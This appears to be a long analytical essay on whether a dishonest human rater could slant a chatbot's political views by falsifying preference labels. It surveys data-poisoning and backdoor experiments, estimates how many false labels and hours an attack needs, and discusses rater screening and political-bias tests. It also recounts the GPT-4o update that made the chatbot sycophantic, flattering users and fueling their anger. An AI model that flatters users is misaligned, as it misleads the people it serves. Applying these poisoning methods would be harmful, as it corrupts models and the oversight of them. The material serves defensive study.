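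There are probably few such people, but the workforce is large. On a project with 10,000 contractors, a rate of one in 2,000 would mean five. We have no good way to estimate the rate, and the Wikipedia and Sora comparisons don't help, because the people involved could see their results or wanted publicity.

### What would settle it

Companies could publish how many raters worked on each project, how many they removed, and why. They would need to count poor work, the use of AI, random clicking and suspected political slanting separately and say how they checked for each, because a count of zero for political slanting would mean little from a company that had never looked for it. It would also help to know how many labels each removed rater had supplied and how long the rater had worked before anyone noticed.

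The firms that supply raters already record some of this. Mercor told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task. Another contractor shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. That wording could cover several kinds of misconduct, so firms would need to record more specific reasons for a count to be useful.

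Published removals would still miss raters who were never caught. An anonymous survey could reach some of them if it protected people who admitted lying. In a method called randomised response, each rater privately tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she answers "yes". If it lands tails, she truthfully answers whether she has ever slanted a label for a cause. One person's "yes" therefore doesn't show that she has misreported. If nobody had misreported, about 50% would say yes, and if 5% had, about 52.5% would. With 2,000 answers, the estimated share of misreporters would typically be off by about two percentage points, so the survey could detect misreporting if it were common, but not if only one rater in a thousand did it.

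Researchers could apply the test of intent to real raters by hiring people with strong views on abortion and telling half of them that nobody would use their labels. If the other half favoured their own side more often, at least some of them were probably misreporting. Researchers could also run two advertisements for the job, naming its political subject in only one, to find out whether people with a cause are more likely to apply when they know what they will be judging.

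## How many false labels would it take?

A partisan who gets rating work and sees prompts on her subject still has to give enough false labels to change the model. Since 2023, several research groups have put false labels into training data, trained models on it and measured the effect. Some got a clear effect from one or two hundred false examples, while others used more than 16,000.

Much of this spread comes from differences in what the researchers let the false rater do. An ordinary rater controls only the label, which *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) calls arguably the most realistic case. In many of the experiments, though, the false rater also wrote the prompts or the answers, so those results apply to someone with more control than most raters have.

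### Flipping labels and nothing else

*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment that changed only labels. The researchers trained a chatbot based on LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on a public dataset of about 330,000 comparisons. They flipped 5% of the labels, about 16,500, to make the chatbot give longer answers, which would cost more for customers who pay by length. The chatbot gave a longer answer than an honestly trained one on 73% of test prompts, and its average answer grew from 63 tokens (the word pieces that models read and write) to 86.

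However, they had searched the whole dataset for the most useful labels to flip. When they picked suitable labels at random, the chatbot gave the longer answer on only 57% of prompts. A chatbot no wordier than the one it was compared with would do so about half the time, so most of the effect had gone. The random flips also did more accidental damage, raising the share of harmful answers from 7.4% to 13.7%, compared with 9.9% for the carefully chosen flips.

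A real rater can't search everyone else's comparisons for the best ones to falsify. Length is also an easier target than opinion. Every answer has a length, so almost any comparison can teach the model to prefer long answers, whereas only a few comparisons involve abortion.

### Choosing the prompts as well

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tested the backdoor that Casper and colleagues had warned about, in which a secret word makes a model misbehave. Their dishonest rater could write prompts and label answers, but not write the answers. They used about 42,500 of Anthropic's comparisons and LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

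With only 212 false labels, or 0.5% of the data, the smaller reward model scored the safer answer higher 43% of the time on prompts containing the secret word, down from 73%. On all other prompts it was as accurate as before.

The finished chatbot was much harder to change. Rando and Tramèr had to falsify about 5% of the labels, or roughly 2,100, before the secret word made either size of chatbot give harmful answers. When they falsified only labels about murder, 3% was enough (about 1,300 labels), although the effect carried over poorly to other subjects. An ideologically motivated rater would resemble this narrower case, because she wants to change the answers on her own subject and may not care about the rest.

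Rando and Tramèr thought that a 5% share might be impractical in practice. They suggested that ordinary disagreement among honest raters makes RLHF tolerant of false labels. They also assumed, in the false rater's favour, that nobody checked her labels and that the company reused her prompts when it trained the chatbot against the reward model.

### Writing the answers too

The next experiment came closer to politics. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a chatbot mention a chosen name favourably or unfavourably. The names included Planned Parenthood, Refugees and Antifa, along with companies such as Pfizer. In separate tests, they added 3,500 false comparisons to a dataset of 349,000 (1%) and 2,000 to one of 44,000 (4.6%). They then trained an 11-billion-parameter model, FLAN-T5 XXL, against a reward model for three rounds.

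An attempt counted as successful if the desired answers became more common with each round and made up at least 10% by the end. Of 24 attempts, 18 succeeded. In the test with 44,000 comparisons, the chatbot ended up mentioning each of the six names favourably in at least 95% of its answers, even when the user had asked about something else. Turning the chatbot against a name was harder. In the same test, only 1.9% of its answers mentioned refugees unfavourably, and with the larger dataset, only 1.2% mentioned Planned Parenthood unfavourably.

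Here the attacker supplied the winning answers, and the chatbot learned to imitate them before the reward model scored anything. A rater who only marks other people's answers can't supply any. Baumgärtner and colleagues estimated that an attacker who could influence only the reward model would probably need a chatbot that already gave the wanted kind of answer more than about 5% of the time, because training can only reward answers that the chatbot produces.

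That condition may not stop a partisan rater. A chatbot that answers questions on abortion many times will sometimes give one side more space than the other, and she can reward those answers when she sees them. She would find it much harder to introduce an argument the chatbot never makes.

### False facts from 200 examples

The MIT study *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) tested whether a single user could plant false claims in a model through the feedback buttons. Most of its experiments trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 examples. Of these, 200 (10%) were false and the rest were ordinary feedback on unrelated subjects.

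The researchers first gave themselves direct access to the data, so they could insert any prompt, answer and label. After training, the model chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of its answers to open questions. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

The researchers then limited themselves to what a user can do. They chose the prompts and voted answers up or down, but the model wrote every answer. They tried to teach it that an invented animal existed. The model picked this false claim in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and in 51% to 65% afterward, depending on how they worded their prompts.

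A user's access had very little effect on the model's answers to open questions. When asked what the animal was, the model went back to its original answer, even after training on 5,000 examples, 40% of them false. With 10,000 examples, half of them false, the false claim appeared in only 16% of answers. This is the more important result for a rater, because people mostly ask chatbots open questions.

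In one exception, with the same 200 false examples out of 2,000, the model learned to write code with a particular security flaw in 60% of open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to make it contradict what it has already learned. A political slant seems more like the flawed code than the invented animal, because a chatbot can already argue either side of the abortion debate. This is only an analogy, which they did not test, but it is a good reason not to be reassured by the failures on open questions.

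The effect also depends on the training method. The main results came from a method that learns from separate votes on single answers. When Hillel and colleagues switched to DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the effect was only about 11% on multiple choice and 5% on open questions. They describe this as comparable to the main result, but it is several times smaller. A rater who compares pairs may therefore have considerably less influence than the main results suggest.

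In a test with false financial headlines, researchers mixed 100 false examples with 10,000 ordinary ones. The model still chose the false headline in 73% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 34% without any false examples. Adding ordinary data did little to protect the model, which seems to contradict the expectation that false examples matter less when they make up a smaller share of the data.

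### Number or share

A single rater has little influence in a large dataset if the effect of false labels depends on their share of the total. If it depends on their number instead, a larger dataset gives no protection.

Rando and Tramèr concluded that the share of false labels mattered more than the number. In the final stage of training, two passes over a dataset with 3% false labels produced a working backdoor, but a less effective one than a single pass with 5%, although the two passes included more false examples in total. This is a weak test, because the second pass also repeated the honest examples, and Rando and Tramèr never varied the size of the dataset.

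Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of training text in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. One hundred documents failed, but 250 worked at every model size, even though they made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's text and only 0.00016% of the largest model's.

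The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train an existing language model further on a smaller set of examples. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests whenever a secret phrase appeared. When they raised the number of correct examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of false examples.

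These results are compatible with the dilution arithmetic because few of the honest examples were about the same thing as the false ones. In the fine-tuning tests, nearly all the added honest examples were harmless instructions, which had no bearing on what the model should do after the secret phrase. In the MIT study, the ordinary feedback was not about the false headlines, and Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is why it failed to cancel them.

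By contrast, a rater who slants labels on abortion has to outweigh other raters' labels on the same subject. Suppose honest raters give 1,000 labels on abortion and prefer the balanced answer by 600 to 400. If she adds 200 labels for the slanted answer, the two answers tie at 600 each. Adding 99,000 comparisons about cooking and software would do little to break the tie, but if the company added 9,000 more honest labels on abortion with the same 60–40 split, the balanced answer would lead by 6,000 to 4,200.

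A dishonest rater's influence depends on how many labels she submits when the rest of the data concerns other subjects, but on her share of the labels when other raters are judging the same thing. She would therefore have the most influence on a subject that few others have labelled.

Souly and colleagues' finding doesn't show that 250 documents could change a model's opinions. A model trained on honest text has no learned response to a meaningless phrase, so the false documents have nothing to overcome, but false documents about abortion would have to compete with the vast number of arguments the model has read from every side. Souly and colleagues tested only narrow behaviours, such as producing gibberish or switching from English to German, and wrote that more complex behaviour might need more examples. They did not check whether the effects would survive the later training that turns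 a language model into a chatbot. Continued training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch.

The false examples in that study were also whole documents, or prompts with complete answers, rather than labels. The pretraining result is therefore more relevant to activists who publish web pages than to activists who work as raters.

According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), Nika and colleagues proved in 2025 that an attacker who adds false comparisons to a fixed dataset may need a large number of them to mislead RLHF. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) repeats the point and proposes versions of DPO that can withstand a limited number of flipped labels. The proof concerns added comparisons, whereas flipping an existing label also removes an honest one. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack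 to LLM Alignment* shows that an attacker can sometimes get the same reward model with fewer flips than an earlier attack used. The numbers in these experiments are therefore not minimums, although an attacker would need to see the whole dataset to reduce them this way.

### Experiments on political views

Only a few experiments have tried to change a model's politics. The most relevant is *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024), which fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on 1,000 left-leaning or right-leaning answers about a single topic, such as race or immigration. The models then answered open questions on six topics, and GPT-4 classified each answer as left, right or neutral. Scores ranged from -1, if every answer leaned left, to 1, if every answer leaned right.

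Both models shifted toward the slant. GPT-3.5 shifted more, and some of its shifts on the economy came close to 2, the largest possible. The slant also spread to subjects the training answers had not covered. For example, after training on right-leaning answers about race, GPT-3.5 gave strongly right-leaning answers about science.

Smaller amounts also worked, but unevenly. Training on 100 left-leaning answers about gender and sexuality moved Llama-2's score on immigration from roughly neutral to about -0.7, while 100 right-leaning answers hardly moved it. When Chen and colleagues mixed 1,000 slanted answers with 52,000 general-purpose examples, making about 2% of the data slanted, the model's views still shifted substantially. As in the MIT study, the general examples were not a large set of balanced answers on the same topics, so they did little to counteract the slanted ones.

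This is the best evidence that a modest amount of slanted material can change a model's politics, but the models learned from complete answers that GPT-4 had written on request. The researchers say they did not design the experiment to reflect how a malicious person would get such data into a real model. The experiment is informative about raters who write ideal answers, as some do, but much less so about raters who choose between two answers. A company that worries about partisan raters should probably worry more about the raters who write answers.

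Other researchers have also shifted models' political outputs by fine-tuning. *POW* (2025), a study of which political positions models will express, reports that David Rozado, who has run political orientation tests on dozens of models, did this with politically aligned text. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Phi-2, Mistral and Llama-3 to express positions ranging from the progressive left to the conservative right. Fine-tuning made the models' outputs match these positions much more closely, while explicit prompts improved the match only slightly. In both cases the researchers controlled the training text.

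In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) altered 3% of the comparisons in a public Anthropic dataset and trained 22 models with DPO. They aimed to make the models mention "Trump" or "Immigration" more often whenever a user typed a trigger phrase. The false rater could rewrite the winning answer and add the trigger phrase to the prompt.

The results varied widely between models. Mentions of Trump rose by 96 percentage points in Llama-2-7B and by 86 in Llama-3-8B, but by less than 2 in Gemma-2-9B and Yi-1.5-9B. Mentions of immigration rose by 64 points in Llama-3-8B and by less than one point in its successor, Llama-3.1-8B. A model's size did not reliably predict how easily it would change. Fu and colleagues found a log-linear relationship between the share of altered data and the effect, and warned that even small shares could change a model a great deal. However, they counted mentions,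 and a chatbot that mentions Trump more often may be praising or criticising him.

Measuring a model's views is itself difficult. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, fine-tuned four models on eight datasets, half of them political and half neutral. They gave each model the Political Compass Test, a set of 62 statements that places people on an economic scale and a social one. Fine-tuning changed the scores, but political text did not change them more than neutral text. For instance, Llama 3's economic score moved significantly in three of four tasks after neutral text and in two of four after political text.

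This doesn't refute the earlier findings, because Kamal and colleagues compared political text with neutral text, not left-wing text with right-wing text. When Chen and colleagues gave their models the same test, those trained on left-leaning answers and those trained on right-leaning answers moved in opposite directions, which random drift would not explain. But it does mean a change in a model's score after a rater misreports is not enough to show that she caused it, because training on honest labels might have changed the score as much.

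### From labels to hours

If each label takes five minutes, 200 false labels take about 17 hours, and falsifying 10% of a dataset of 100,000 comparisons takes about 830 hours. A freelancer working ten hours a week could produce the 200 labels in less than two weeks, but would need more than a year and a half to falsify 10% of the dataset. A full-time rater could do the latter in 21 weeks, if the company gave her that much of the work.

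| Experiment | False examples | Hours at five minutes each | What the false rater controlled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | about 16,500 of 330,000 | 1,375 | Labels, chosen from the whole dataset | Longer answers on 73% of prompts |
| Rando and Tramèr, reward model | 212 of about 42,500 | 18 | Prompts and labels | Wrong on most pairs after a secret word |
| Rando and Tramèr, finished chatbot | about 2,100 of 42,500 | 177 | Prompts and labels | Harmful answers after a secret word |
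| Baumgärtner and colleagues, larger dataset | 3,500 added to 349,000 | 292 | Answers and labels | Four of six names praised in at least 95% of answers |
| Hillel and colleagues, direct access | 200 of 2,000 | 17 | Prompts, answers and labels | False claim in 93% of open answers |
| Hillel and colleagues, user's access | 200 of 2,000 | 17 | Prompts and labels | False claim chosen in 51–65% of multiple-choice questions |
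| Chen and colleagues | 1,000 added to 52,000 | 83 | Prompts and answers | Political views shifted on several topics |

One person could manage most of these totals. Five minutes is more than enough to pick the better of two answers, but probably too little to write one. At 20 minutes each, the 1,000 slanted answers in the last row would take 333 hours to write instead of 83.

The hours in the table also assume that every task gives her a chance to lie. In the earlier example, where 1,000 of 100,000 comparisons concerned abortion, she needed about 167 labels to cancel a 60–40 majority. That would take 14 hours if she could pick her tasks. If the company assigned them at random, she would have to label a sixth of the dataset, which would take about 1,390 hours, or 35 weeks of full-time work. If three people voted on each comparison, she would have to label just over half of all the comparisons,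 which would take about two years.

A tutor who writes her own prompts, or a specialist whose project covers only political questions, could produce enough false labels in two or three weeks of spare time, whereas a generalist could hardly do so at all.

### When human labels train an AI judge

A rater has fewer labels to falsify when a company uses its raters to train an AI judge. If the company trains the judge on 2,000 human labels, she needs only 17 hours to falsify 10% of them. If the judge then labels 100,000 comparisons, falsifying 10% of those by hand would take her 830 hours.

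But if an AI judge always picks the answer that its training makes more likely, it does not reproduce raters' labels in proportion. On a 60–40 question with 10% false labels, the balanced answer still has 54% support, so the judge picks it every time and her labels have no effect. If she supplies more than a sixth of the labels on that question, the judge picks the slanted answer every time. An AI judge can therefore remove a small slant or spread a larger one across the whole dataset.

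The reward model in ordinary RLHF is already a judge of this kind, and the experiments suggest that it is the easiest part to mislead. Rando and Tramèr needed ten times as many false labels to change the chatbot as to mislead the reward model. Training with a modern judge might skip some of the steps between the reward model and the chatbot, for example by using the judge's verdicts directly in DPO, but none of these experiments tested this.

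In *Best-of-Venom*, the chatbots' answers became more slanted as training went on. The misled reward model preferred slanted answers to the best honest answer about 80% to 95% of the time, although its training data did not include that comparison. In most tests, the first round of training against this reward model doubled the frequency of slanted answers. Baumgärtner and colleagues also had a reward model trained on honest data choose among the same chatbots' answers. It picked few slanted answers until most of the answers were slanted, so the false labels in the misled model's training data caused much of the slant.

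A rater cannot falsify labels in training that doesn't use them. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that no human preference labels enter the training when developers score answers with fixed rules, such as whether a sum is correct. Fixed rules work for mathematics and some kinds of programming, but not for most political questions. An AI judge that works only from written principles also needs no labels, but developers may still use human labels to choose between versions of it. A rater on that project could help select the version that favors her political views, and she might do so with a few dozen labels.

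### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested a lone rater in ordinary working conditions. In the experiments on political views, the researchers wrote or chose the answers. Most of the experiments on labels measured something other than political views, such as answer length or whether the model responded to a secret word.

A suitable test could start with 100 raters who each label 1,000 comparisons, with prompts assigned at random. If one prompt in a hundred concerned abortion, each rater would see about ten. One rater would falsify only those ten, and she would control nothing but the label. Researchers would train one chatbot with her false labels included and another with her honest labels in their place, keeping everyone else's the same. They would train each chatbot several times, because repeated training on the same data can produce slightly different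 models.

Given Kamal and colleagues' results, researchers would also need a third chatbot, for which the same rater falsified ten labels on a neutral subject such as cooking. If false labels about cooking changed that chatbot's views on abortion as much, the shift would have nothing to do with her politics. Researchers should measure those views before and after training by asking open questions in several wordings, and they should include other political subjects in case the slant spreads as it did in Chen and colleagues' study.

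Ten labels would probably change nothing, so the researchers would have to increase her share until the chatbot's answers shifted. If that happened at a much smaller share than the dilution arithmetic predicts, it would support the view that one committed rater can matter. The researchers could then add honest comparisons, first on other subjects and then on abortion, to see whether only the abortion comparisons protect the model. They could also rewrite the guidelines for all 100 raters and compare the resulting shift with the one she caused, to test the view that the company's choices matter more.

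A university group could run a small version, since the MIT study used a 7-billion-parameter model and a few thousand examples. It would have to test several models, though, because the same false data had very different effects on closely related models in Fu and colleagues' tests.

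## Would the checks find such a rater?

Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody would check their dishonest rater's labels. Companies do check, and they sometimes dismiss people over what they find, including several contractors who had used chatbots to do their rating. But most checks are designed to catch carelessness, cheating or misunderstanding. A rater who lies for a cause may understand the guidelines and do careful work on every subject but one.

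### What the checks can detect

The simplest check is a comparison whose answer the company already knows, often called a golden question. Managers mix these in with the ordinary work. A rater who gets many of them wrong has probably misread the guidelines or is clicking at random. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes using them to motivate raters too. The question about South Africa's president would make a good golden question, because one of the two answers names the wrong person.

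Comparing two fairly balanced answers on abortion would not expose a rater who deliberately misreports for ideological reasons. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) explains that raters genuinely differ and that a preference comparison has no true label to test them against, so the usual ways of measuring accuracy don't carry over. A company can still write political golden questions about clear violations of its guidelines, such as an answer that tells the user how to vote. These would catch a rater who rewards open propaganda.

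Companies can also compare raters with each other, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. Suppose a rater labels 1,000 comparisons, ten of them on abortion, and matches the majority of her colleagues 75% of the time when she is honest. On the abortion prompts, the majority always prefers the balanced answer, and she would agree six times if she were honest. If she picks the slanted answer all ten times, her overall agreement falls from 75% to 74.4%, which is too small a drop for a manager to notice.

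Sorting the same labels by subject can reveal a rater who slants answers on one subject, but only if the company has enough labels from that rater on that subject. If each honest rater chose the slanted answer 40% of the time, only about one in 10,000 would choose it on all ten abortion labels. With only three abortion labels each, about 6% of honest raters would choose it every time.

A reviewer can also recheck a sample of each rater's labels. If the sample is a random 5% of her labels, there is a 60% chance that it includes none of the ten on abortion. If it includes one, the reviewer sees only a single debatable choice. The company would learn more by sampling heavily from contested subjects.

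Other methods examine the labels without considering who gave them. A program searches the data for comparisons that fit badly with the rest, and the company discards them or asks someone else to judge them. *SAFER* (2025) proposes using a reward model's internal features to pick out problematic or unusually influential comparisons. It also cites research in which attackers got past conventional defences by flipping only 0.3% of the labels. Those attackers could calculate which labels to flip, which a rater can't do.

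Once a check flags a rater, the company can retrain her, drop her labels or dismiss her. The right choice depends on why her labels look odd, which can't be determined from the tally by subject. The tally was based on the assumption that all honest raters are equally likely to choose the slanted answer, but real raters have stable convictions. Someone who sincerely opposes abortion might choose the slanted answer on that subject nearly every time.

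### A label does not record a reason

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, point out that a comparison shows which answer won but not why. They tested how much this can distort what a model learns when every label is honest.

They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, to respond to prompts containing the phrase "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that didn't. GPT-4.1, standing in for human raters, then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. It did not favor the word itself, since it preferred the answer without "AI" 79% of the time when two answers were otherwise similar.

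The labels still favoured the word "AI" because the better answers tended to use it. In 41% of the training pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned AI, while in 0.12% only the rejected one did. With human labels, the figures were 36% and 1.3%. The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's labels gave the answer with "AI" a higher score in 77% of otherwise similar pairs. Further training raised the share of answers mentioning AI from 19% to 100%.

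Hahm and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with nine other biases, including populism, militarism and praise for particular brands. In each case the bias became more common when a reward model picked the best of several answers. Existing methods for making RLHF more robust either did not fully solve the problem or lowered the quality of the answers.

Nobody lied in this experiment, and a reviewer who judged the pairs again would have agreed with nearly all the labels. No check on raters could have prevented the result, because the bias came from the model's own answers.

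The same missing information makes a misreporter hard to identify, because her false label looks just like a sincere colleague's. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that a rater's working conditions can also change her labels, which adds another innocent explanation. Asking raters to explain their choices, as OpenAI's Project Lily does, gives a reviewer more evidence, but a rater willing to give a false label may also give a false reason.

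### One liar among twenty believers

An invented example shows how much this matters. A company has 200 raters. One of them deliberately slants her labels on abortion, and 20 others sincerely hold the same view. The company runs a screen that flags the misreporter 90% of the time and each of the sincere raters half of the time. For simplicity, it never flags anyone else. The chance that a flagged rater is the misreporter is then:

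0.9 / (0.9 + 20 × 0.5) = 0.9 / 10.9 ≈ 8%

The screen is good at catching the misreporter, but she is so outnumbered that most of the people it flags are honest. If the company dismissed everyone flagged, it would lose about ten honest raters and still have a 10% chance of keeping the misreporter. The share of raters with her view would fall from 10.5% to about 5%.

A better screen that flagged only a tenth of the sincere raters would raise the chance that a flagged rater is a misreporter to 31%. That chance falls sharply if misreporters are rarer. Suppose a project has 10,000 contractors, of whom five misreport (one in 2,000) and 1,000 sincerely share their view. With the original screen, fewer than 1% of the flagged raters would be misreporters. Adding a second screen of the same quality would help much less than it seems, because it would probably react to the same convictions and flag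 the same honest people.

Whether the company needs to tell lying raters from sincere ones depends on which of Coyne's roles it gives them. If they are there to apply the designers' standard, the company can discard any label that departs from it without investigating the rater's motives. It could also correct a sincere rater by explaining the guidelines again. If the company instead wants evidence of what the community thinks, the 20 sincere raters are part of the answer. A screen that removes half of them distorts the result and could easily do more damage than the misreporter.

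### Whose judgments remain

Screening raters can change a dataset's values even if the screen has nothing to do with politics. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for raters who contradicted themselves in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people score how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. One PRISM rater scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly reply, 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms rater gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

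Such contradictions were common. The typical PluriHarms rater gave the two items scores at least 15 points apart in about a third of the similar pairs they judged. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points higher for harm than the less consistent half. A company that kept only the consistent raters, even for non-political reasons, would therefore end up with a stricter dataset. The paper's abstract presents the 13 points as the shift caused by filtering, but in the analysis they are the gap between the two halves. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by roughly half as much.

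The result warrants caution. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much a rater's scores varied among prompts on one theme, compared with a random selection of the same rater's prompts. A rater who draws careful distinctions within a theme could look inconsistent by this measure. The effect on verdicts also depends on panel size. In a related simulation that repeatedly drew panels of five, using only the more consistent raters flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent ones flipped it on 11. They did not test whether filtering improves a trained model, which they call an open question.

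Political views did not predict who was inconsistent, and age, education and income were not useful predictors either. A consistency screen would therefore probably not remove more conservatives than liberals, but it would not find activists. Ghafouri and colleagues note that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency check while measuring something the company didn't ask about. The same is true of a rater who consistently applies a political standard, whether or not she knows it isn't the company's.

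Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 labelling project would add $250 and would be enough to find people who answer almost at random. To find raters who read the instructions differently, a company would have to compare groups of raters and interview 10 to 20 of them about how they reach their judgments. The most thorough set of checks, which includes these comparisons and interviews, would add at least half to the project's cost.

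Screening raters for agreement selects for values more directly. When OpenAI hired raters for InstructGPT, it turned down applicants who often disagreed with its researchers. This excluded some people who would have labelled badly and probably some who understood the task but had different values. The raters it hired therefore agreed with the researchers more than the applicants as a whole did. That is reasonable if the raters' job is to apply the researchers' standard, but it weakens any claim that the resulting model reflects what people in general prefer. It also means that OpenAI influenced the labels through hiring, before labelling began.

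### Testing the finished chatbot

A company that misses a dishonest rater might still notice her effect on the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published tests of political bias since late 2025.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a set of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, which range from an angry liberal wording to an angry conservative one. The neutral question about the American border asks what role it plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while the angriest conservative one begins by claiming that the country is being invaded. Another model grades each answer for five faults:

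- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- giving a political opinion as the chatbot's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing to engage without a good reason

The result is a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and says its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Uneven coverage was one of the three most common faults, and it is also the fault a partisan rater would be most likely to produce.

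Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in each pair ask for the same kind of help from opposite political perspectives, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two answers show similar depth, engagement and evidence. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic ran Claude with its usual system prompt and GPT-5 without one, which may explain part of the gap between them. Claude's score may also not hold for businesses that replace the prompt with their own.

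Both companies have kept testing. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, and describes the test as a routine step before each launch. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October, still lists the company's test among its safeguards but gives no newer scores. These tests matter because people still supply some of the training signal. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, workers from outside platforms choose between answers, evaluate safety and do adversarial testing.

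A shift on one topic would hardly change either overall score. Abortion, if it is one of OpenAI's 100 topics, accounts for five of the 500 questions. If the score on all five went from 0.1 to 1, the worst possible, a simple average would rise by only 0.009, less than a third of the gap between o3 and GPT-4o. In Anthropic's test, a topic has nine of the 1,350 pairs. A Claude model that failed all nine abortion pairs would score about 94.4% instead of 95%, and Anthropic called the differences among models scoring between 94% and 97% very small.

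Staff who looked at each topic separately could see much more, and outsiders can do the same with Claude because Anthropic has published its questions and grading instructions. In the earlier example, a rater with 1% of the labels on an almost evenly divided question cut the balanced answer's frequency from 60% to 55%. Testers would need about 1,500 answers from each version of the chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. That is cheap for a large company, but if it tested 100 topics this way, about five would raise a false alarm at every release, and retraining without any misreporting could cause real shifts in others.

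The graders may also miss a subtle slant. In a check on 250 prompts, Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* found that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one was noticeably clearer or more persuasive. Claude gave such pairs lower ratings. The two models still agreed on 92% of individual pairs in the main validity check, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. High agreement between AI graders suggests that random error is low, but it would not reveal a slant that both graders missed.

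Even a clear result on abortion would not show that a rater had caused it, because new training text, a change in the guidelines or a shift in the workforce could also produce it. The company would have to search the labels on that topic, where it would again have trouble telling the liar from the twenty believers.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows that a change in feedback can alter a chatbot and still pass the tests. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update made ChatGPT too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

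The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check, and that users' ratings probably made the flattery worse because they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

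Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. No test measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the results were positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made it clear that something was wrong, and on Monday the company began restoring the old version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and the flattery appeared in all kinds of conversations, so many people could notice it. But a small tilt in answers about abortion would appear only when someone asked about abortion, and most people would read one such answer with nothing to compare it to.

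The case is limited as evidence about raters because nobody intended the change and the ratings came from a very large number of users. OpenAI also changed its process afterwards, promising to test for flattery, give more weight to its testers' impressions and block launches over problems with a model's behaviour. Its political test came about five months later, so there is now a check for political shifts, whereas there was none for flattery in April 2025. Staff still find a problem before release most easily when they already have a test for it.

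### A trial with planted misreporters

A company could test its checks by planting misreporters among its raters. A small team would pay 100 people to slant their labels on abortion, half towards each side. It would also recruit 100 people with equally strong views, again from both sides, and ask them to follow the guidelines as honestly as they could. Both groups would work alongside ordinary raters for two months. The staff who check quality would not know who the recruits were or how many, and the team would delete all 200 people's labels before training.

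The most important result would be the difference between how many misreporters and how many sincere raters the staff flagged. If they flagged 90 misreporters and only five sincere raters, the checks would be detecting dishonesty, but if they flagged 90 and 80, the checks would be detecting opinions. The groups would need to be large, because catching 18 of 20 misreporters would be compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 68% to 99%. Catching 90 of 100 would narrow the range to about 82% to 95%.

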